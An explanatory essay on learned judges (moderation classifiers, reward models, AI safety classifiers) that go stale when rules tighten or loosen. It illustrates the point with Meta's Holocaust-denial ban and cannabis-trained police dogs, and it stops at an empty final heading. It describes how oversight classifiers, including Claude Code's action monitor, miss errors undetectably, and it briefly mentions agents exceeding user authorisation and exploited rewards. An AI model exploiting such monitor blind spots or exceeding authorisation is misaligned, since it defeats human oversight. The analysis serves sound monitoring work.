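# Tightening and loosening the rules when a trained judge is out of date

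## What a stale judge is and why the direction of change matters

A learned judge is a machine-learning model trained on human verdicts to decide, in people's place, whether to allow something. Examples include classifiers that remove social media posts, reward models whose scores developers use to train other models, and AI graders that mark another system's work. These models take their standards from the examples people labelled, so if the overseers later change the rules without updating the model, it becomes a stale judge that still applies the old rules.

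"Rules" here means the overseers' current written standard. Much of the technical literature calls this standard a "policy", a word that machine learning also uses for the behaviour of a trained agent.

A tightening forbids something that the old rules allowed. A stale judge still lets such items through, and each one is a wrong pass. After a loosening, which allows something that the old rules forbade, the judge still stops items it should let through, and each of these is a wrong block. The two errors differ in who they affect and how easy they are to find.

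### Why overseers hand over their verdicts

Overseers train judges because human attention is scarce. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a "limited oversight budget", using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot's real objective is how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. The paper's proposals include collecting the careful verdict on a small fraction of cases, training a model to predict it, and using the predictions for the rest.

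Social media platforms have limited money as well as limited time for reviewing content. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that platforms earn very little per item, so they have few staff, little hardware and a small budget relative to the enormous number of decisions. Frontline reviewers therefore follow exacting written standards that leave them little discretion, and the platforms train classifiers to predict what those reviewers would decide. These classifiers filter content by checking every item and removing the ones they judge forbidden.

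In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built a small filter of this sort. A person watched an AI agent learn Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as steering the paddle in Pong too near the bottom of the screen. A classifier, the "Blocker", then learned to imitate those interventions, after which "the human retires and the Blocker takes over for the rest of time". They estimated the human time by multiplying the seconds a person needs per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone, catastrophes would have been so rare that each would have taken about 100,000 observations to find, raising the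 total to 110 days. The same arithmetic applies to retraining a judge after a rule change, because someone has to find and label new examples of whatever the new rules treat differently, and those may be rare.

A judge can also decide when to interrupt a human. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users to approve commands one at a time. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic then replaced one of the requests with a plainly dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. They may have been more careless than real users, because they were working in a test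 environment with none of their own code at stake. The classifier now rules on most risky actions, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Unlike the Blocker, that classifier is a rule-reading judge. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its rules are in a prompt that the model receives along with each action. Its owners can change the rules by editing that prompt. The case for sparing human attention is the same for both kinds of judge, but only a judge that has its rules solely from training must be retrained when they change.

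In the third use, the judge scores another model during that model's training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" as a training signal for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to give higher scores to the preferred clips, and trained the agent against those scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which took between half an hour and five hours per task in the experiments with real raters. To make good use of that time, the researchers trained several versions of the reward model and sent people the pairs on which the versions differed most, although on some tasks this selection made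 the results worse. A stale reward model has a wider effect than a stale filter because its old standards shape the behaviour of the model it trains.

### A change in the rules and a change in the traffic

A judge can also fail while its rules stay the same. Saunders and colleagues saw this in Road Runner, where they defined a catastrophe as losing a life on the first level. Their first Blocker worked well for millions of frames. After about 16 million, the agent learned to earn extra points by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger in that unusual position, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The definition of a catastrophe was the same, but the traffic, meaning the stream of items that reaches the judge, had changed. The researchers spent twenty minutes correcting mistakes in the old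 labels and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell by a factor of twenty. For shifts in the agent's behaviour more generally, they suggested further rounds of human labelling under the original rules.

A rule change alters the correct verdict for an item without changing the item itself. Training the judge on more examples with the old labels would only reinforce a verdict that is now wrong. Statisticians distinguish rule changes from traffic changes using two probabilities. If X is an item and Y is its correct verdict, P(X) describes the traffic and P(Y|X) describes which verdict is correct for a given item. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) defines "real concept drift" as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays fixed, and "virtual drift" as the reverse. A pure rule change is therefore real concept drift. In practice the two kinds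 of drift often occur together, and Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, treat both as ordinary hazards for a deployed safety classifier, because its standards date from its training and its traffic keeps shifting.

Going stale is also different from being open to exploitation. *Controllable AI* (2026) lists them as the two ways a learned reward can fail. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to a trusted earlier version. The penalty limits how far a bad reward can pull the model, but it doesn't fix the reward.

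Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolicyShiftGuard* that whether an image is acceptable depends on both the image and the rules in force. One set of rules in their test allows exposed nudity in medical or educational settings, while a stricter set for families blocks it everywhere. Of their 265 test images, 262 are acceptable under some sets of rules and unacceptable under others. A judge that sees only the image cannot be right about any of these 262 under every set.

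Real rules change often enough for this to matter. Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, describe the rules of social media as "frequently updated". A single revision can also change many labels. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, assembled a benchmark of 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and 10,000 of them received a different label after one change of rules. They built the benchmark to test adaptation, so the share may be smaller in ordinary traffic.

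### The newly forbidden set and the newly allowed set

Any revision sorts items into four groups. Some were forbidden and still are, and some were allowed and still are. A stale judge's answers remain correct for both of these groups. The other two are the newly forbidden set, which the old rules allowed, and the newly allowed set, which the old rules forbade. Ant Group's researchers used the same four groups to make training data for *SingGuard* (2026), a rule-reading judge. They edited a rule, for instance by widening its scope or adding an exemption, and then reassessed whether the same sample was safe or unsafe.

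Adding an exemption loosens the rules even if every prohibition in the text is unchanged. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote more permissive versions of their rules by cutting or narrowing the list of violations and adding or widening exceptions, and stricter versions by doing the opposite.

A judge that was perfect under the old rules blocks exactly what they forbade. After a pure tightening, everything it blocks is still forbidden, so its only errors are the newly forbidden items, all of which it passes. After a pure loosening, everything it passes is still allowed, so its only errors are the newly allowed items, all of which it blocks.

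Real judges make mistakes. When Anthropic tested the Claude Code classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it missed 17%. But if the traffic stays fixed, the direction of a rule change still determines which way the error counts can move. When the rules tighten, any newly forbidden items the judge was already blocking change from wrong blocks to correct ones, and those it was passing become wrong passes. So a tightening can only add wrong passes and remove wrong blocks, and a loosening can only do the reverse. An overcautious judge might even agree with the rules more often after a tightening, although the judge itself hasn't changed.

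Many revisions tighten some rules and loosen others. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, which announced new rules for the use of its Claude models in August 2025, added a section prohibiting malicious attacks on computers and networks. It also revisited the company's broad restrictions on political content. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* describes the second change as a loosening, in which narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses replaced a blanket prohibition. A judge that had only the earlier rules would wrongly pass some requests about cyberattacks and wrongly block some about politics. Classifying such a revision as stricter or looser overall would miss one of these two kinds of error.

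### One million items a day

In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000,000 items a day. The old rules forbid 2% of them, or 20,000, and a perfect learned judge blocks exactly those.

Precision and recall measure how well the judge is doing. Precision is the share of blocked items that the rules forbid, so wrong blocks lower it. Recall is the share of forbidden items that the judge blocks, so wrong passes lower it. Under the old rules, both are 100%.

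Suppose the overseers tighten the rules and forbid 2,000 more items a day. The rules now forbid 22,000 items, but the stale judge still blocks only the original 20,000. All of those blocks are correct, so precision stays at 100%, but recall drops to 20,000 out of 22,000, or 90.9%. If the overseers instead loosen the rules and allow 2,000 of the original 20,000 items, the judge still blocks all 18,000 that remain forbidden, so recall stays at 100%. But 2,000 of its 20,000 blocks are now wrong, so precision drops to 90%.

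| | Old rules | Tightening | Loosening | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items forbidden by the current rules | 20,000 | 22,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Items the judge blocks | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong passes | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Wrong blocks | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 100% | 90.9% | 100% | 90% |
| Block rate | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

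The same fault can look large or trivial depending on the measure. Engineers often report a false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that a judge blocks. After the loosening, the judge blocks 2,000 of the 982,000 harmless items a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, but one in ten of its blocks is wrong. Overall accuracy is no more helpful, because the judge still agrees with the current rules on 99.8% of items after either change.

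The invented figures are close to real ones. Meta's *Precision* explains how the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates precision: reviewers relabel a sample of the items it has acted on as violating or not. This is an audit, a check in which people or a trusted slower process re-decide some of a judge's verdicts under the current rules. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that it removed less than 1% of content, with a precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The stale judge in the example has a precision of 90% after the loosening. But a judge with up-to-date rules and a normal number of mistakes could have the same precision, so a company cannot tell from this figure alone that its judge is stale.

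The bottom row of the table shows that the block rate, the share of all items that the judge blocks, stays at 2% throughout. It is free and available every day, but anybody running such a system can't use it to detect these errors. After a tightening, the judge wrongly passes some items, and these add nothing to the count of blocks. After a loosening, the wrong blocks were already in the count the day before, when they were correct. When both changes happen at once, the block rate even equals the true share of forbidden items, although the judge gets 4,000 items a day wrong.

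The judge's own output can't show that it is out of date when only the rules have changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic computed from the items alone depends only on which items arrive. If the mix of items, P(X), stays the same, the statistic keeps the same distribution even if the correct verdicts for those items, P(Y|X), change. The block rate and the judge's confidence scores are such statistics, because the judge works out each verdict and score from the item alone. In the paper's trials, pure concept drift, where only P(Y|X) changes, left every unlabelled warning measure exactly unchanged. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise states that, without correct labels, a monitor can detect only drift that involves the inputs.

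The argument assumes steady traffic. If people hear about a loosening and post more of what it allows, a stale judge's block rate will rise. An increase in material that the rules still forbid would also raise it, and only new verdicts under the current rules can distinguish the two causes.

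## A tightening: Meta's ban on Holocaust denial

On 12 October 2020 Facebook, since renamed Meta, tightened its hate-speech rules, which also covered Instagram, to prohibit any content that denies or distorts the Holocaust. Bickert (2020) announced the ban in *Removing Holocaust Denial Content* and warned that enforcement "cannot happen overnight" because the company needed time to train its reviewers and automated systems. Later that month, Jewish Insider reported in *Facebook content policy chief explains Holocaust denial ban* (2020) that Facebook was already removing denial but was still training its moderators, and expected "full-force" enforcement within weeks. Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, said that pages promoting denial were still easy to find.

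The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, later investigated a post that had stayed up after the change. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. Its decision of 23 January, *Holocaust Denial* (2024), overturned Meta's choice to leave the post up and describes the post's history in detail.

### One post and six reports

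On 8 September 2020, about five weeks before the ban, an Instagram user with about 10,000 followers posted a meme of Squidward, from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. A speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust" contained supposed population figures meant to show that six million Jews could not have been murdered, and a claim that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war. When other users objected, the poster replied that the claims were "real history". The post had fewer than 500 views.

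Users reported it six times for hate speech, four times before the ban and twice after it. Automation handled four of the reports, and human reviewers handled the other two.

| | Automation | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 3 reports: either a verdict that the post was acceptable or closure without review | 1 report: found acceptable on 7 October 2020 |
| After the ban | 1 report: closure without review | 1 report: found acceptable on 25 May 2023 |

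The user who made the May 2023 report appealed, and when Meta's system automatically closed the appeal, the user appealed to the Board. Meta looked at the post again only after the Board selected the case, and then removed it. By the second human review, the ban had been in force for more than two and a half years.

Meta and the Board disagree about whether the post was ever allowed. Meta told the Board that, before October 2020, it would have removed Holocaust denial only if the post also contained other hate speech or broke another rule, and it found neither here. The Board thought an older clause against "mocking the concept, events or victims of hate crimes" already covered this post and most other denial. Meta's internal guidance now names the Holocaust as an example of a hate crime. But Meta doesn't log changes to that guidance, as it does for its public rules, so outsiders can't check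 whether the example was there in 2020.

Meta read its rules as allowing the post until 12 October, while the Board read them as prohibiting it from the day it went up, with the new clause mainly spelling out what was already banned. The effect on a trained judge would probably be similar either way. If reviewers had been letting denial through, a classifier trained on their verdicts would have learned to do the same.

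### Why the post stayed up

A stale judge would explain the post's survival, but so would several other faults, and the evidence for some of those is better.

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had fewer human reviewers, Meta introduced the automation that closed the later report and the appeal. The system closed review jobs that met certain criteria and kept potentially "high-risk" reports open. Closing a report means that nobody will review the post, not that the post is allowed, and the system could have closed this report whatever the rules said about the Holocaust. Outdated judgment could still have played a part if Meta estimated risk with a model trained on the old rules, because that model might have ranked Holocaust denial too low. The Board's description of the criteria is too general to show whether this happened.

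The human verdict of May 2023 is the one clear misjudgment under the new rules, and Meta accepted that it was an error. Nobody knows why the reviewer made it, because Meta doesn't require the reviewers who handle its large volume of reports to record their reasons for leaving a post up. This one may have been applying the old standard, or may have known the new one and taken the cartoon for a joke. The poster later told the Board that it was a parody of the far right, but the Board found no sign of that in the post. Human reviewers can be out of date, as models can, but without a recorded reason nobody can tell whether a reviewer applied an outdated standard or read the post carelessly.

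There is no direct evidence against Meta's classifiers. Any automated verdict that the post was acceptable must have come before the ban, because the only later report that automation handled was closed without a verdict. On Meta's reading of its old rules, any such verdict was correct.

The classifiers may still have failed without leaving a trace. They can remove a post or send it to a person, as the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) explains, but none removed the Squidward post between October 2020 and May 2023. An out-of-date classifier would have missed it, but so would an up-to-date one that couldn't interpret the meme or that checked only new uploads. The Board doesn't say when Meta retrained its classifiers for the new clause or whether Meta ran them again on old posts.

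Old posts are a particular problem after a tightening. The invented platform with a million items a day only had to judge new items, but a real platform also hosts years of earlier material, and a stricter rule can turn some of it into wrong passes as soon as it takes effect. If the judge checks items only when they arrive, retraining it won't remove any of these. The Board held that Meta should apply the new rule to an old post whenever a user reports it or automation detects it. But it objected to penalising people for posts that the rules allowed at the time of writing. Meta removed the Squidward post but gave the account no strike, because the post was more than 90 days old.

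The case therefore shows that Meta's enforcement as a whole failed to catch up with its rules on this post, but not that an out-of-date classifier was the reason. The Board concluded that when a company changes its rules, it must promptly update its reviewers' training materials and its classifiers, and must also measure whether those updates have worked. Meta had no way to measure this for Holocaust denial.

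### A label too broad to measure the new clause

The Board asked Meta how effective its systems were at removing Holocaust denial, and Meta could not provide any data. Reviewers labelled posts that broke the new clause "hate speech", the label they also used for slurs and every other kind of attack on a protected group. Meta could count how much hate speech it removed, but it couldn't tell how much of that was Holocaust denial, or how much denial it had missed.

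An invented example shows how easily a broad label can hide a failure. Suppose a thorough audit of a platform finds 100,000 items of hate speech, of which 1,000 are Holocaust denial. The judge removed 90% of the other hate speech but, because it is out of date, only 10% of the denial. That makes 89,100 items plus 100, so its recall for hate speech as a whole is 89.2%. If it had handled denial as well as the rest, its recall would have been 90%. The difference is less than one percentage point, and the overall figure doesn't show which clause caused it. With a separate label for denial, the same audit would show a recall of 10% for that clause.

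Even that audit has to include posts the judge passed, because checking only removals will reveal no wrong passes, however detailed the labels are. Meta lacked both a label for denial and its reviewers' reasons for leaving posts up, and each gap made the other worse. It couldn't pick out denial among its removals or find out why reviewers had passed the rest.

The Board recommended that Meta systematically measure the accuracy of its enforcement against Holocaust denial and collect more detailed data, including on posts removed by mistake. It accepted that this would take considerable resources but thought the technical obstacles could be overcome. It also argued that more detailed labels could improve enforcement by giving classifiers and reviewers better training material.

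Meta's response, *Holocaust Denial Post*, last updated in March 2024, takes the opposite view of how labels affect training. Since November 2022, the rules had listed Holocaust denial as one example of "harmful stereotypes", and Meta said it routinely measured accuracy for that group as a whole. It gave all harmful stereotypes the same label because this "improves the performance of our classifiers".

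Meta's claim is plausible, since a classifier may learn more from many examples under one label than from a few under each of several. Neither Meta nor the Board gave figures to support its claim. The two aims need not conflict, because reviewers could record the exact clause for measurement and engineers could still merge the clauses when they train the classifier. This would take reviewers' time, and someone would have to build the system.

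### What people outside Meta could find

Without internal figures, the Board commissioned its own assessment of Holocaust denial on Meta's platforms. The researchers relied mainly on CrowdTangle, a tool for searching social media, and could see only public posts. They found that content using explicit terms, such as "Holohoax" or the title of a neo-Nazi propaganda film, had declined markedly since October 2020. Denial continued in less direct forms. Some users replaced vowels with symbols, and others implied denial through memes and cartoons. Searches for neutral terms brought up credible material, while some searches for more charged terms led to denial. The researchers also found that denial was easier to find on Instagram than on Facebook and drew more interaction there.

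The decline in explicit terms suggests that the ban had some effect, since reviewers and automated systems can easily recognise such words. It is weaker evidence than a removal rate, because users who knew about the ban may have changed their vocabulary. Some of the coded posts probably came from users disguising material they would once have posted openly, and an up-to-date judge could miss those too. That explanation fits the Squidward post less well, because the post went up before the explicit ban existed, so its author can't have chosen the cartoon to get around it. The researchers did note, however, that people often use children's characters to avoid moderation in general.

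CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, tested enforcement more directly by reporting posts and counting removals. According to its *Policy Recommendations Regarding Meta's Policy Advisory Opinion Request on Holocaust Denial*, submitted to the Board during the case, Meta removed only 20% of the posts CyberWell reported. One post accusing Jews of inflating the number of victims had more than 200,000 views. Because CyberWell chose the posts, the 20% is not an estimate of Meta's recall, and a random sample of denial might have given a different result. The figure also combines every stage of the process, so a report that automation closed unread would count against Meta the same as one that a reviewer misjudged. The result still suggests that the Squidward post was not an isolated case.

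### After the decision

Meta agreed to implement the measurement recommendation in part. It would keep measuring harmful stereotypes as a group, but would also analyse the prevalence of Holocaust denial and the accuracy of its enforcement in selected markets. It would send the results directly to the Board. Meta said a global review was less feasible because it collects this data market by market.

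Meta also corrected its explanation of the closed appeal. The Board had understood from Meta's answers that the pandemic automation was still in force in May 2023. Meta now said that it had since changed how the system worked and had kept the COVID-19 name internally because renaming it would have been technically difficult. It admitted that its answers could have been clearer. Under either explanation, the appeal ended without a human review.

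There is little public record of the promised analysis. In *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2024) summarised Meta's progress that August without mentioning the analysis, and noted that the company gives the Board confidential updates between its public reports. The indexes of Meta's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 do not list the Holocaust denial case. Meta may have delivered the analysis privately and closed the matter, but outsiders would still have no figure for how well it enforces the clause.

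Related work has moved slowly. The Board had separately asked Meta to publish its internal audits of hate-speech enforcement. In its report for the second half of 2024, Meta was still working towards sharing accuracy data with the Board in confidence. A year later, Meta described a company-wide shift from automated detection towards user reports, and the first version of a new system for measuring "enforcement precision and reviewer effectiveness". If precision has its usual meaning here, it is the wrong measure for this failure, because tightening the rules doesn't lower it. Relying more on user reports may not fix the failure either, since six reports didn't get the Squidward post removed.

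At the time of the decision, Instagram's guidelines didn't mention Holocaust denial and referred users to Facebook's rules. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that Meta has since unified its rules across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, its text-based network.

Public evidence about enforcement still comes mostly from outside Meta, and it rarely covers the ban on Holocaust denial separately. In *Letter to Meta*, US senators Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich (2025) cited a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic behaviour on Meta's platforms, which they linked to the company relaxing other rules in January 2025. That figure covers far more than Holocaust denial. Jewish Insider's *Meta defends content moderation policies* (April 2026) reported that Ben Good, Meta's director of content policy, had told a conference that the company still removes Holocaust denial and distortion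 as hate speech, and had promoted its use of AI to track them. At the same time, the ADL released a report that documented antisemitism spreading unchecked on Instagram.

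## A loosening: drug-detection dogs after cannabis became legal

A drug-detection dog works much like a learned judge. When many American states legalised cannabis, hundreds of dogs were left out of date. Trainers put the smell of a drug on a toy, let the dog find and play with it, and teach the dog to sit or bark at the source. *Detection Dogs* (Lee, 2013) describes how US Customs and Border Protection gave its dogs six weeks of this training, then another six weeks with the officers who would handle them. An alert often leads officers to search a car, so it corresponds to a block. An alert to cannabis that the car's owner may legally carry is a wrong block.

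The comparison with machine-learned judges has limits. Engineers can retrain one model and copy it everywhere, while trainers have to work with each dog separately. A dog's alert also leads to a human search rather than a final decision. How dogs learn is poor evidence about whether AI judges stop applying old prohibitions, so researchers have to test that on the models themselves.

### One alert for several drugs

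Police dogs in Washington, D.C. learned to detect cannabis, methamphetamine, ecstasy, cocaine and heroin. According to the D.C. Police Complaints Board's *Marijuana Trained Drug Detection Canines* (2021), the dogs can distinguish the five odours but give the same signal for all of them. The shared signal caused no problem while all five drugs were illegal, because any of them would have justified a search.

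Suppose a dog with a perfect nose alerts to 100 cars, of which 60 contain only cannabis and 40 contain heroin, cocaine or methamphetamine. Before legalisation, all 100 alerts are correct. If 50 of the cannabis cars contain an amount that is legal afterwards, half of the alerts are then wrong. The dog still detects heroin as accurately as before, but its handler can no longer tell which alerts are for heroin. If the dog barked for cannabis and sat for everything else, the handler could still rely on the 40 alerts for the other drugs. Meta similarly lost information when its reviewers gave Holocaust denial the same label as all other hate speech.

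Even a separate signal for cannabis would leave some doubt, because the law often depends on facts a dog can't smell. When Colorado legalised cannabis, for example, it allowed people aged 21 or over to possess up to an ounce. A dog can't signal the owner's age or the weight of the cannabis.

### People v. McKnight

Colorado's voters legalised cannabis possession in 2012 through Amendment 64 to the state constitution. In *People v. McKnight* (2019), the Colorado Supreme Court decided how this affected the police's use of drug-detection dogs. The case began with a traffic stop in Craig in February 2015.

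An officer saw Kevin McKnight's pickup truck facing the wrong way in a one-way alley. He followed it to a house where police had found drugs almost two months earlier. The truck stayed there for about fifteen minutes, but nobody got out of it or left the house. When McKnight drove on and failed to signal a turn, the officer stopped him and recognised his passenger as someone who had used methamphetamine "at some point in the past".

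The officer called for a dog named Kilo, trained to detect the same five drugs as the dogs in Washington. Kilo sniffed around the truck and barked at the driver's door. Officers then searched the truck by hand and found a pipe with methamphetamine residue in a compartment under the rear seat. A jury convicted McKnight of two drug offences.

Until then, the law on dog sniffs had assumed that a trained dog could reveal only illegal drugs. The US Supreme Court had reasoned that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband, so a sniff that reveals nothing else is not a "search" under the Constitution. Police therefore need no particular suspicion to carry out such a sniff. The dog's alert could then give them probable cause (a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime), which allows them to search a car without a warrant.

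Justice William Hood, writing for the majority, found that the assumption no longer held in Colorado. Even if Kilo detected cannabis accurately, his alert could now be "a kind of false positive", because he had been trained to respond to cannabis as if it were always illegal. His sniff could reveal something a person was legally entitled to do in private. Hood compared the sniff to pointing a thermal imager at a house, which the US Supreme Court had already counted as a search because it could detect lawful activity inside.

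The court therefore held that a sniff by a cannabis-trained dog is a search under Colorado's constitution, and that police need probable cause before using such a dog. A lower court had required only reasonable suspicion, which takes less evidence. The drugs previously found at the house and the passenger's vague history did not amount to probable cause, so the court excluded the pipe from evidence and upheld the reversal of McKnight's convictions.

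Kilo probably did smell an illegal drug in the truck. The officers found no cannabis there, and the majority inferred that he had not been alerting to a legal drug. But courts judge a search by what the police knew beforehand, and these officers could not tell which drug Kilo had smelled. Legalizing cannabis had therefore made his alerts to illegal drugs as hard to use as his alerts to cannabis.

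### The dissents

Three justices dissented. Chief Justice Nathan Coats pointed out that federal law still prohibited cannabis in Colorado. He argued that Kilo therefore still detected only unlawful activity, and that the majority had created a right to privacy for people committing a federal crime. In 2015 the same court had refused to count cannabis use as "lawful" under a state statute protecting lawful activities, and Coats saw no reason to treat it differently here. The majority replied that prosecutors could not rely on federal law while declining to argue that it overrode Amendment 64.

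The disagreement was partly about which rules Kilo should have been applying. If federal law was the standard, he was not out of date. Meta and its Oversight Board had a similar dispute over whether the company's old rules already prohibited Holocaust denial. People need to agree on the current rules before they can say whether a judge is out of date.

Justice Carlos Samour accepted, for the sake of argument, that people had a right to privacy in their legal cannabis, but he denied that this right covered odours that had escaped from a car into the public air. He also noted that voters had not been asked about police searches when they approved Amendment 64. In a footnote, he warned that the ruling made cannabis-trained dogs "largely obsolete", because officers who already have probable cause can usually search a car without a dog. The Colorado Sun (2019) also concluded that the decision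 would almost certainly force these dogs into retirement.

### How other courts have ruled

Florida allows medical cannabis and hemp but not recreational cannabis. In *Stephon Ford v. State of Florida* (2025), the state's Fifth District Court of Appeal considered a search in which a dog named Polo had alerted to a Lyft car. Officers found seven jars of cannabis, along with crack cocaine, ecstasy and methamphetamine, in a passenger's bag. Polo gave the same alert for every drug he was trained to detect, and the police had no other grounds for the search. The court held that such an alert is no longer enough by itself to justify a search.

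Unlike McKnight, Ford lost his appeal. The police had followed the precedents in force in September 2020, so the court let prosecutors use the evidence under the "good faith" exception. Under the ruling, officers can still use a cannabis-trained dog without probable cause, but they need more than its alert before they search. The decision conflicts with an earlier one from another Florida district, so how much an alert counts may depend on where in the state the police stop the car.

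In a separate opinion, Judge Pratt suggested several ways to keep dogs useful. Police could use dogs with no cannabis training, or train dogs to give a different alert for cannabis. They could also keep the existing dogs and ask the people in the car questions to rule out legal cannabis as the cause of an alert. This last option keeps the dog as an out-of-date judge and has a human check what its alert can't show.

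Michigan's courts have moved in the same direction, though less far. In April 2025 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the smell of cannabis alone does not justify searching a car, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan Supreme Court rules odor of marijuana alone isn't reason enough* (2025). That November it declined to hear *People v. Zeller*, in which a cannabis-trained dog had alerted to a car. Casemine's *Zeller and the Post‑MRTMA Landscape* explains that the police also had a driver's tip that the passenger was carrying methamphetamine. One justice wrote separately to stress that the smell of cannabis alone would not have been enough. In 2016 the Colorado Supreme Court had similarly called alerts ambiguous but still counted them alongside other evidence.

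### Retiring the dogs

Many police forces replaced their dogs rather than argue about each search. In Virginia, a law that took effect in March 2021 barred police from stopping or searching people solely because of the smell of cannabis, and possession became legal in July. The Los Angeles Times' *Since the nose doesn't know pot is now legal, K-9s retire* reported that the state police were retiring 13 dogs and that many smaller forces were retiring one or two each. A trained replacement cost up to $15,000, and some departments that couldn't afford one closed their dog units. The new dogs learned to detect drugs such as cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine, but not cannabis.

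Ohio faced a larger cost after its voters legalised recreational cannabis in November 2023. In *Ohio's legalization of marijuana is putting nearly 400 police dogs out of work*, Orsagos and Shipkowski (2024) reported that police would have to retire nearly 400 dogs. Two state legislators proposed grants of up to $20,000 for each replacement, or almost $8 million in total. One of the legislators doubted that anybody who voted for legalisation knew it would cause this problem.

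Some forces found other uses for their dogs. The D.C. Police Complaints Board learned that police in Lansing, Michigan, still used them to locate drugs after a court granted a search warrant. Denver's police kept the option of using theirs in areas under federal jurisdiction. In Whitman County, Washington, sheriff's deputies kept their dogs but had to document additional reasons for each search, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Marijuana legalization puts extra onus on police K-9s' human partners*.

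Possession of up to two ounces of cannabis became legal in Washington, D.C., in February 2015, and the police department told its officers that the smell of cannabis on an adult was no longer grounds for suspicion. When investigators interviewed a dog handler about a complaint in March 2021, he didn't know that this order had any implications for dogs. He had used his dog as he had before legalisation, and the resulting search turned up only cannabis. The Complaints Board doesn't give the amount, so the alert may not have been a wrong block. But the department had updated its rules without telling this handler how to apply them to his dog.

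Traffickers also learned to take advantage of the dogs' single alert. A police supervisor in Quincy, Massachusetts, told the Los Angeles Times that they burned cannabis in their cars while delivering other drugs, so that a defence lawyer could blame the alert on a legal substance. Replacing the dogs with ones not trained on cannabis would defeat this tactic and prevent alerts to legal cannabis, but the new dogs would also miss illegal quantities. Fred Helfers, a dog trainer and former narcotics investigator in Washington State, raised that objection in The Daily Herald's *With legal pot, police dogs retrained to 'leave it'*. He called the rush to abandon cannabis training a "knee-jerk" reaction and asked how police would catch traffickers or people carrying more than an ounce.

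### Whether a dog can unlearn an odour

Police and reporters often explain these retirements by saying that a dog can't forget cannabis. WBUR's *Legalization Is Putting Some Pot-Sniffing Police Dogs Out Of A Job* says that a dog trained on it "can't be untrained". The head of the US Police Canine Association told the Los Angeles Times that a trained behaviour "never goes away".

Despite his objection, Helfers was helping police departments in Washington State with "extinction" training, in which a dog stops receiving rewards for alerting to cannabis. He said the initial training took about 30 days and was followed by daily reinforcement. Mary Cablk, a scientist who studies detection dogs, told Lee that unlearning an alert is fairly straightforward, although the dog will still smell the drug. Similarly, according to *Calibrating canines*, trainers who use a rubber toy as a dog's first target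 often have to extinguish the dog's response to rubber afterwards, because the material is so common.

One experiment suggests why an alert can be slow to fade. Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, taught 28 Labradors to sit when they smelled a test chemical. Half the dogs heard a click before each reward. In a later session, the researchers withheld the reward from all the dogs but kept clicking for those used to it. The dogs that still heard the click kept up the alert better than the others. A signal that a dog associates with reward can therefore help sustain the habit after the reward has stopped. But a single session is much shorter than a month of extinction training, so the result doesn't show that the habit is permanent.

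Dogs don't seem to forget an odour just because they stop encountering it. Waggoner, Lazarowski and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of learning an increasing number of odors*, found that dogs recognised odours with 100% accuracy after 12 months without encountering them. This seems to contradict a law enforcement agency, quoted by Snopes, that kept its dogs, stopped using cannabis in training and said that the skill faded. Both could be right, because a dog that never encounters cannabis can't learn that alerting to it no longer brings a reward, whereas a working dog may encounter it often. But if a handler rewards an alert to a car containing both cannabis and heroin, the dog may learn that alerting to cannabis still brings a reward.

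Proving in court that the retraining worked is harder. Larry Myers, a veterinarian who testifies in cases about detection dogs, told Lee that defence lawyers could challenge the evidence that a dog had stopped alerting to cannabis. *A Sniff by a Pot-Detecting Dog Requires Probable Cause*, an article on the McKnight ruling, adds that a retrained dog needs periodic tests to show that it still ignores the drug. A department that buys a dog with no cannabis training avoids this argument, which may explain why so many departments paid for new dogs even though retraining was possible.

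### Adding fentanyl

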